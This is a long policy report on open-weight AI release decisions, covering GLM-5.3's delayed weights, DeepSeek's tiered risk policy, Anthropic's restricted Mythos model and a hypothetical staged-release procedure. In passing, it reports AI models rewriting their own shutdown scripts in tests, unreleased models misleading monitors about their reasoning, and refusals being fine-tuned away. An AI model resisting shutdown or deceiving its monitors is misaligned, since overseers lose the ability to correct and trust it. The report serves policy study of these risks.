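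Z.ai released the weights on time, announcing them on the evening of 28 August, two weeks after 14 August, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The confusion comes from KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article that says the announced date had passed but also dates the weights to 28 August and concludes that Z.ai delivered as announced.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under a new licence that permits most of what the MIT licence does but adds a condition. A company that sells access to AI models and whose group earns more than $10 billion in a year must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, according to KIberblick.

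Reviewing large hosting companies could do some good, because they might serve the model to millions of people without adequate filters. But these companies are among the least likely to attack anybody, while a criminal group with no declared revenue can download the weights without review. As a safety measure, the clause is therefore aimed at the wrong users. It makes good commercial sense, because large hosts are also the companies best able to undercut Z.ai's own hosted service.

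### Fourteen days compared with ninety

Many security researchers give a software developer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized this deadline. Researchers sometimes allow less time when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and more when a fix is nearly ready.

At launch, Z.ai's register listed 53 flaws as disclosed and 2,383, or nearly 98% of the total, as still under embargo. Once the weights were published, other people could run the same model on the same software and find some of the embargoed flaws again. The number of those flaws that had received their full 90 days by the time the weights came out depends on when the partners had reported them.

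| When the partners reported the flaws | Flaws past the 90-day limit on 28 August |
|---|---|
| All on 14 August | None; the limit would fall on 12 November |
| Evenly over the 90 days before launch | About 371 (2,383 × 14/90), or 16% |
| All by 30 May | All 2,383 |

The last case is unlikely if GLM-5.3 helped find most of the flaws, because even GLM-5.2 didn't come out until mid-June. If the partners reported every flaw at launch, the weights became public two weeks later, 76 days before the 90-day limit. Developers would have needed to repair about 170 flaws a day to finish in those two weeks, compared with about 26 a day over 90 days.

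These figures probably overstate the danger. An embargo often continues after a flaw is fixed to give users time to install the fix, so some of the 2,383 may already have been harmless. Attackers would also need to find the flaws again and turn them into working exploits, which GLM-5.3 does much less reliably. Anthropic had also given some defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. A longer delay helps only if maintainers use the time, and a volunteer who suddenly receives nine reports, the average per project, may not.

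Even so, 14 days is hard to defend as a period for repairs, though it may have been reasonable for testing the model's own safeguards, the purpose Z.ai gave. To protect the owners of flawed software, Z.ai could have tied the release to the register, for instance by waiting until developers had repaired most of the serious flaws.

### What outside testers found

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model in that area, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, published their own assessment on 29 September. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, much as Claude Mythos Preview could, and judged that GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to limit misuse. They acknowledged that the same capabilities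 could benefit defenders.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in one comparison from Anthropic's assessment, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance. About five months before Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available to everyone, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to offer widely and had released it only to selected defenders.

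Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to distrust open ones. But organisations with less to gain reached similar conclusions about what GLM-5.3 can do:

- Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with Z.ai's own account.
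- The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks that each required several stages. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions.

GLM-5.3 could exploit software in tests, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after its release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. His point is a fair reply to predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a group that runs its own copy leaves no records with Z.ai. A month is also a short time for attackers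 to plan and carry out a serious attack and for someone to discover it.

The model's size may have slowed its spread. The full version takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and KIberblick called the hardware requirement the real filter. But by its own figures, a computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a compressed version. That price would stop many amateurs but not an organised criminal group. An attacker who could afford such hardware could already have paid $20 for hosted access, as KIberblick pointed out, but Z.ai could monitor and suspend a hosted account.

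### Could the review have stopped the release?

Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would publish the weights in two weeks, though it had not finished the evaluation that was supposed to come first. It could still have changed its mind, since no contract or law seems to have required it to publish, but it would have had to break a public promise, disappoint developers who had planned around the date, and explain to shareholders why a model it was selling to the public was too dangerous to release for download.

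A fixed date helps defenders by telling them exactly how long they have, and it prevents a company from using "safety evaluation" as an excuse to keep a valuable model closed indefinitely. Z.ai described the work as additional evaluation, so it may have made the main decision before launch, based on earlier tests, and set aside the two weeks to fix what it could.

That interpretation is plausible, but it means Z.ai used the delay to prepare for release, not to conduct a review that could have ended in withholding the weights. Such a review would have required Z.ai to decide beforehand what result would lead it to keep the weights private. Neither the launch coverage nor the model card mentions such a threshold. The H5N1 advisory board, by contrast, had the option of recommending against publication of the full papers and initially did so.

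The published results don't show what the two weeks changed, either. The model card lists the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores that Z.ai announced at launch. Z.ai may have strengthened the model's refusals without retesting its skills, but nothing in the card suggests that the company tried to make the model worse at exploiting software. KIberblick concluded that outsiders couldn't judge what the delay had achieved. A delay of fixed length is weaker evidence of a safety motive than one that lasts until a problem is fixed, by the test that separated safety from advantage at DeepMind.

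Some evidence still suggests that Z.ai took the risk seriously. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 three days after launch but waited 14 days for GLM-5.3, and the new model's capabilities seem to account for the extra delay of about 11 days. This was a small precaution, but it suggests that Z.ai either saw a risk or saw some benefit in acknowledging one.

### Which explanation fits?

Commercial strategy explains most of what Z.ai did. Open models had helped rescue the business, and its shares had jumped when it promised to open GLM-5.2. During the two weeks, it could sell access to GLM-5.3 while nobody else could host it. Its new licence then gave it some control over the largest potential competitors. The warning may also have been good advertising, as sceptics suspected of OpenAI in 2019, because calling a model too good at hacking to release immediately makes it seem capable.

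Z.ai's shares closed down 3.6% on 14 August, according to KrASIA. This is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, since the same shares had risen 48% in a morning two months earlier and the fall may have had nothing to do with the delay. The delay also cost Z.ai little, because paying customers could already use the model. The case is therefore not a fair test of motives, which would require a release decision that went against the lab's commercial interest.

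Shared alarm better explains the delay itself. Z.ai had not publicly delayed a model for safety before, and it did so only after American companies had restricted their most capable cyber models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary precautions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploits. Z.ai adopted some of its competitors' approach, but not the part that would have kept the model closed.

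State policy seems to have permitted both the delay and the release. Beijing was already considering limits on open models in July, so Z.ai's public show of caution may have been partly meant for officials, but no report describes an order to wait or to publish. China's export controls on AI cyber tools, described in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), were still a proposal in October, well after the weights were released.

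Norms inherited from academia may still explain Z.ai's decision. Tang had defended openness in writing beforehand, and Z.ai gave away its strongest model, whereas Black Forest Labs keeps its best versions on its own servers. But releasing open models had become a common way for Chinese companies to win users from expensive American competitors. In Ding's biotechnology sample, founders' backgrounds appeared to matter less once competing firms published too. A company started by a professor and one started by a hedge fund might therefore have made the same choice in that market.

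Academic norms should also have applied to the safety evaluation, because a university group that spent two weeks testing a model would normally publish what it tested and found. The model card explains the benchmark scores down to time limits and software versions, but reports no results from the evaluation that delayed the release.

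## Do labs without university origins decide differently?

Labs without university origins have decided differently from one another, so Z.ai's decision to publish a model that could exploit software is not by itself evidence that its Tsinghua background influenced it. DeepSeek, which began in a hedge fund, and Thinking Machines, an American company started by former OpenAI staff, publish their models' weights. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell hosted access and have restricted or held back some of their strongest models. What a lab sells explains these choices better than where its founders came from, though government policy also explains some of them.

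### DeepSeek's conditions for opening a model

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risks. The company promised to keep releasing weights, mostly under the MIT licence, but its most capable models will have to meet extra conditions first. The policy may be China's first on the risks of advanced AI written specifically for open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek had earlier evaluated its models for such risks but kept the results private, according to a report that Chang and Hsiao relayed in September 2025 in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*.

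The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that this includes models that copy themselves, resist changes to their goals or seek power. For each kind of risk, DeepSeek's evaluators must determine what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

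Filters on DeepSeek's servers do not protect a downloaded copy of a model, so DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately. Every model it plans to open must also be tested in all four areas with the hosted safeguards turned off, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

Those safeguards can make a large difference. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its models. ChinaTechNews reported that in Concordia's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. Testing only the hosted version would therefore have shown less than a third of the rate that someone who downloaded the model might see.

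### Three tiers

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models separately for each kind of risk. It ignores overall rankings. A model with average overall scores can therefore still reach the top tier for cyberattacks.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before opening the weights |
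|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably still work after release, consideration of staged release, and approval by a committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

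A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, and the analysis estimates how close a model comes to it with the company's safeguards in place. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek may therefore keep the weights private after the review. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, it announced no conditions under which it would keep that model's weights private.

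DeepSeek still has a lot of discretion. It relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. For an L2 model, it has to consider staged release but doesn't have to adopt it. It has to record an L3 model's safety margin internally, but ChinaTechNews noted that it has not committed to publishing the full analysis.

Outsiders will see some of DeepSeek's reasoning, because each model card must confirm that the company assessed the model, name the risk areas, summarise the results and give reasons for the release, according to 程. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 contained no such account of its safety evaluation. Still, a company summarising its own case for release may well leave out the weak points.

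### Who approves the riskier models

A new AI ethics committee at DeepSeek has to approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model. It must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that manage releases.

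DeepSeek's committee resembles the local committees that review dangerous biology research in the United States, but it is less independent. The 2026 American policy calls for members without conflicts of interest, and a national body then advises the agency funding the work. At DeepSeek, the product team helps judge releases it may benefit from, and the company's policy gives no funder or regulator a say.

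刘 wrote that it is not yet clear whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have a track record. The first good test will be an L3 model that the company could profit from releasing openly.

### Other labs can raise DeepSeek's limit

DeepSeek compares its models with the strongest open-weight model available at the time, so the upper limit of L1 rises whenever any lab releases a stronger one. DeepSeek can then release the weights of more of its own models without asking the committee.

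Suppose the ExploitGym test alone decided the cyber tier and GLM-5.2, which completed 39 tasks, was the strongest open model. A DeepSeek model that completed 100 would be L2. Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which completed 130, the same DeepSeek model would fall to L1, although it would be just as capable of cyberattacks.

A sensible argument for a moving limit is that if attackers can already download a stronger model, withholding a weaker one protects few people and deprives defenders of it. But this depends on the weaker model being no easier to use. GLM-5.3 needs expensive hardware, so a slightly weaker model that ran on an ordinary laptop could let many more people carry out the same kind of attack.

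Small steps can also add up. One lab opens a model slightly stronger than the last, other labs catch up under standard procedures, and each release seems to add almost nothing. According to 程, DeepSeek's evaluators will record each model's marginal and cumulative contribution to each risk. These records could expose the buildup, but L1 models do not go to the committee, so it is unclear who would act on the cumulative figure.

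The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves, because it depends on the leading hosted models. DeepSeek's next model is more likely to be L2 if American companies offer stronger models, but if they keep their best models to themselves, the boundary stays where it is and DeepSeek reaches L3 sooner. Models available only to selected customers are a difficult case. If DeepSeek counted Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, as a hosted reference, it could more easily open a model that Anthropic might consider too dangerous to sell widely.

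The red lines are the part of the policy that competitors should not be able to move. DeepSeek took some of their categories from a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. However, the special analysis of how close a model comes to the red lines starts at L2, so which models receive it depends on the moving limit.

### Thinking Machines and the Inkling models

Thinking Machines made a similar comparison when it released Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), the company concluded that the two models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It acknowledged that matching existing models was not enough, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

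The company tested the models in three ways. Its staff looked for dangerous knowledge and practical skills in areas such as biological weapons and hacking, tested for broader misuse, and tried harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access, including FAR.AI, which looked for weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous capabilities. Those versions remained comparable to existing open models.

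The fine-tuning test goes further than DeepSeek's, which, according to news reports, removes the filters on the company's servers but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Users can cheaply train those refusals away, so DeepSeek could underestimate a model's tier unless its test removes them too.

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposed widening access in stages. Selected defenders would first use a model on the company's servers to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it there to build tools that detect attacks, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone published the weights. The company wrote that each step should depend on evidence about the model and on defenders' readiness, so the steps should not lead automatically to release.

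Inkling was not much of a test of this plan, because the company described only one earlier stage for it, access for outside testers, and the models were not among the most capable. The harder questions were still open, including what evidence should justify the next step and what should stop it. Thinking Machines promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions.

The plan also suits Thinking Machines' business, giving the company a commercial reason to publish weights that is unrelated to academic norms. Its Tinker service lets customers fine-tune models on hosted computers, which is one of the proposed stages, and good open models could attract customers to the service. The proposal may still be sound, because hosted fine-tuning lets the provider monitor users and revoke access.

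### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of the risk it posed to software. According to Thinking Machines' summary of Anthropic's account, the model had discovered thousands of new flaws, including some in every leading browser and operating system, and had written working attacks without human help. Project Glasswing gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare before such a model reached the public. In *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, Shen (2026) says the group was American and mentions warnings that the model could make biological weapons easier to develop.

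Anthropic was not alone in restricting a model. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article about the trend, published the same month. The article also covered GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research.

Project Glasswing is fairly good evidence of a safety motive. Anthropic earns money by selling access to its models, so it presumably lost sales by excluding most of its customers. It also gave the model to people who could reduce the harm. Still, a company with other models to sell can afford to restrict one, and the warning was excellent publicity. Keeping the weights private also required no unusual sacrifice, since Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. A lab whose business depends on open models would give up much more by making the same decision.

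The US government also used hosted access to restrict who could use AI models. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, the version for the general public. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The government later lifted its controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

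### The models nobody outside has seen

By late November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their newest models at all. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers had struggled to control in tests. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others questioned whether the companies should train new ones.

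These fears go beyond misuse by customers. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Refusing to sell such a model would keep it from outside attackers but would not make it safe for the company to use. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Both companies said they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and 刘 reported that OpenAI had paused some internal training. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Some employees still feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

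The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot check how widespread these worries were. Readers can more easily confirm that stronger internal models exist, because an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Secret models also distort comparisons between labs. A company that sells hosted access can leave a model unreleased without telling anybody, so outsiders may never learn about its most cautious decisions or about risky uses inside the company. A company that always publishes weights, by contrast, has to explain a delay to people who expect a download.

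### Did Beijing decide for the Chinese labs?

Z.ai and DeepSeek work under the same government policies, which could explain why both publish their weights. State support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not the only cause, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing might end this openness. In June, China's commerce ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. Officials also considered treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. According to The Straits Times, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed in May that developers file a notice for basic open-source tools, that more advanced technology face security reviews, and that the most sensitive models stay unpublished or inside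 China.

Chinese officials had reasons to hesitate before banning open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued that the government could have stopped companies from publishing weights and evidently had not found the risk unacceptable. Open models spread Chinese technology around the world and undercut expensive American services. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need costly hardware. He thought a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests was more likely to change officials' minds.

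President Xi Jinping had called in July for both openness and security. Webster took this as a sign that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

The talks did not lead to a general ban. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's draft (商务部, 2026) exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering the listed technologies immediately.

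China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26 others, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the prohibited technologies included those that use AI to generate malicious code, and the restricted ones included AI tools for finding software flaws. But companies that open-source AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which are approved almost as soon as they file. A general model that can both find flaws and write malicious code is hard to classify under this scheme, because open-sourcing it would ease licensing, while its abilities would bring it under the controls.

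DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, soon completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to an account linked to state television. The account added that companies could carry on with their commercial plans as usual, according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through hosted services without the new restrictions. Through registration, Beijing began to keep a record of who was transferring advanced AI technology and gave itself a way to tighten the rules later.

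American limits on chip exports may also have unintentionally encouraged Chinese labs to release their models openly. Webster pointed out that Chinese start-ups have limited access to advanced chips, which makes it hard for them to serve customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other people provide the computers needed to run the models.

But government policy still leaves companies in China and the United States some choice about whether to release open models. Alibaba and ByteDance each offer both open and closed models under the same Chinese rules. In the United States, Thinking Machines publishes weights while Anthropic does not. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that an American framework of August 2026 invited companies to submit closed models for voluntary review before release and specified that it did not restrict open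 models once developers had released them.

DeepSeek's own policy came seven weeks after the export proposal, eight days after Concordia AI's assessment, and shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic announced delays. The timing fits both pressure from Beijing and alarm across the industry. Complying with export rules was probably not the policy's only purpose, because it covers manipulation and loss of control as well as the cyber abilities that the ministry singled out.

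### Six labs compared

The table sets Z.ai and DeepMind beside four labs that did not come from universities.

| Lab | Origin | Country | Main business | Default release | Response to a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Tsinghua University laboratory | China | Hosted access and subscriptions | Open weights | Published GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks |
| DeepMind | Two founders from academic research; Google owns it | UK | AI for Google's products | Hosted access for its main models | Withheld AlphaMissense's weights, citing unsafe uses |
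| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | China | Hosted access | Open weights | Set conditions under which it may withhold weights |
| Thinking Machines | Former OpenAI staff | US | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights | Tested Inkling and found little added risk |
| Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff | US | Hosted access | Hosted access | Limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit outside any university | US | Hosted access | Hosted access for its strongest models | Staged GPT-2; now requires registration for its best exploit-writing models |

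Three of the six labs publish the weights of their main models, including Z.ai, the only one that clearly grew out of a university group. Even if origin made no difference, there would be a 50% chance of Z.ai being one of the three. The pattern is weaker still if DeepMind counts as university-born, because then one of the two university-born labs publishes its weights and the other doesn't. Six labs are also far too few to separate the effect of origin from those of country and business model, which overlap heavily.

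The table can still rule out some strong claims. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines show that a lab doesn't need a university origin to release open weights, and academic founders did not keep DeepMind open. A lab's business model matches its openness more closely, but not perfectly. DeepSeek and Anthropic both sell hosted access, but only DeepSeek releases its weights. DeepSeek's chip shortages and its need to win foreign users from better-known rivals may explain that difference.

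The responses to danger are harder to compare because the labs faced different problems. Z.ai had to decide about a model that many customers wanted, while DeepSeek has so far only written rules for future ones. Those rules might have allowed Z.ai to release GLM-5.3 much as it did. In exploit tests, the model did better than other open models but worse than the best closed ones. That would have put it in L2 on those tests, and a committee could have approved publishing its weights after a short staged release.

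The labels in the table also don't show how many people at these companies trained at universities. 赛迪研究院's *deepseek大模型生态报告* (2025), an early profile of DeepSeek, lists seven members of the company's research team by university, with five under Peking University, one under Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, under Zhejiang University. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a doctorate in physics, and another founder, Jared Kaplan, was a physics professor.

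Anthropic is less open than it would be if academic training alone led people to publish weights. But comparing these labs does not isolate the effect of academic norms, because all of them have absorbed some of those norms. The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers also found that the norms were weaker for models than for papers.

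## How could staged release and dual-use review work at a university-born lab?

Before training a model, a university-born lab could decide which test results would stop it from publishing the weights and who outside the company could block a release. Z.ai announced neither for GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's reviewers are mostly its own staff, and American dual-use policy barely covers privately funded companies. A spinout would therefore have to build most of the procedure itself, or its university would have to insist on one.

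### The tiered release proposal

Özcan and colleagues proposed that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it, under a system much like the one UK Biobank uses for health data. Other people could experiment with a model in a sandbox without getting its weights. Developers would withhold a model that fitted none of these tiers, and Özcan and colleagues accepted that this might leave most of the world without it.

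They set no numerical thresholds because they wanted government AI safety institutes to work these out with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. That is sensible, but until the institutes do so, a lab with a finished model has no thresholds to measure it against.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, which included fine-tuning the model to carry out malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

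### A trigger set before training

Tern, an invented company, illustrates what a fuller procedure would involve. A computer science professor and four former students founded Tern to develop their university group's method for training models on code. The university licenses the method to Tern and owns 5% of the company. Tern published the weights of its first two models. It has raised $60 million and plans a third model, with 30 billion parameters, to find and repair software flaws.

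Before training starts, Tern pays outside security researchers to write 200 exploit tasks and keep them offline. Its second model completes two of them. Tern commits in writing to an outside review if the third model completes ten or more, and to keeping the weights private if it completes more than 60. Unlike DeepSeek's tiers, these thresholds don't change when a competitor publishes something stronger.

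The numbers are partly guesswork, since nobody can show that a model completing nine tasks is harmless. Setting them early still helps because Tern has not yet spent money on training or promised anyone a download. Tern also tests the model several times during training. If the skill grows faster than expected, as Z.ai said it did in GLM-5.3, Tern can change the training before it has a finished product to defend.

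### Testing the model that outsiders would have

Tern's testers remove the model's refusals, connect it to other software and try each task repeatedly, as an attacker with a downloaded copy would. The third model completes eight tasks in its ordinary form, which is below the trigger. It completes 34 after $2,000 of fine-tuning and with standard hacking tools attached.

Repeated attempts account for some of the difference. A model that succeeds at a task 4% of the time looks unreliable, but it has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56). Tern therefore allows 20 attempts at each task. It also reports what the attack cost, because an attacker with more money might get further.

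Few developers have reported testing of this kind. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked the documentation of 16 well-known open models or model families. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tests of what people could do by modifying the model. None of the documents mentioned staged deployment. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5, an earlier model, mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard the researchers looked for. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't write down.

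### Reviewers who can refuse

Tern's results go to four reviewers: two security researchers from other universities, a maintainer of open-source software and a specialist from a government AI institute. None of them owns shares in Tern, and each receives the same fee whatever the decision. Tern needs three votes to publish the weights. If the reviewers don't decide within 30 days, the weights stay private.

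Tern has put this rule into its articles of association, the document that sets out how a company is run. Otherwise, the directors could ignore the reviewers' advice and publish anyway. All four reviewers also read Tern's research paper and approve it, but only one votes to publish the weights immediately.

### Access for vetted users

Tern then gives free access to the model, hosted on Tern's servers, to 40 organisations that maintain widely used software. Academic researchers can apply to use a sandbox where they can fine-tune the model and study its internal workings but can't copy it.

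Letting all 40 organisations download the weights would be cheaper for Tern, but the risk of a leak grows with each organisation that has a copy. If each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Leaks defeated attempts to limit the release of both LLaMA and Stable Diffusion.

Hosting costs money, as Stanford's Alpaca team found, but a company can cover that more easily than a research group can. Tern sells ordinary customers a version that blocks requests for exploits, and uses the income to pay for the free access. But that income also gives Tern a reason to keep the model on its servers longer than safety requires, so the reviewers decide when this stage ends.

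### Waiting for repairs

The reviewers have chosen 30 important programs for the vetted users to search for flaws. Tern may ask for a new vote once developers have repaired 90% of the serious flaws and the programs' users have had 30 days to install the repairs. Because the list is fixed, Tern can't reach the goal sooner by searching less. The reviewers check progress after 90 and 180 days, but neither date triggers an automatic release of the weights.

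Repairing the listed programs doesn't protect any others, so the reviewers also keep a second list of ten programs that nobody searches until the end. By day 180, developers have repaired 112 of the 120 serious flaws that the users found. A new search of the 30 listed programs finds only five more, but the first search of the ten on the second list finds 38, so the model would still help attackers considerably.

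A strong model might fail this last check for years, because there is always more software to search. So the reviewers treat the result as evidence and don't set a pass mark.

### Publishing the decision

The reviewers vote three to one against publishing the weights. They publish their reasons, including the test scores, the cost of the attack, the dissenting opinion and the date of the next review. They leave out the test tasks and any flaws developers have not fixed. Tern can still sell hosted access, and it publishes a smaller model that completes only six tasks under the same attack.

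Competitors and other researchers can now argue with the decision, which they couldn't do with the unpublished evaluation of GLM-5.3. The same procedure could have ended in release if the ten unsearched programs had turned out fairly clean.

### What researchers can't yet do

Parts of this procedure rely on methods that don't work well yet. Casper and colleagues listed 16 open technical problems in five areas.

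| Area | Open problems | One unanswered question |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Can developers filter out a dangerous skill that is closely tied to a useful one, such as attacking and defending software? |
| Training that resists tampering | 3 | Can a model resist using harmful information that a user supplies? |
| Tests of modified models | 4 | Which attacks should testers try, when they can't afford to try them all? |
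| Staged deployment | 3 | Can a developer put part of a model on users' computers without letting them reconstruct the rest? |
| Tracking models after release | 3 | Can a hidden mark in a model survive fine-tuning and merging with other models? |

The problems with testing affect Tern most. Its testers tried one kind of fine-tuning, and another kind might have raised the score well above 34, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

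### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A lab might avoid some refusals by training a model that never learns the dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea for biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), one on all the text and the others on filtered versions.

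The strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A weaker version also used a small language model in the final phase to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers used questions about subjects such as virology as a proxy for real knowledge of weapons. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

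O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within several hundred steps.

The protection is much less impressive when measured in money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50 in computing. The attacker also needs suitable text, which may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues reported that the dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, but nobody has established how good an attacker's data needs to be.

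The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes harmful subjects reduced this problem. None of the safeguards the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Their models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, so the results may not carry over to a leading model.

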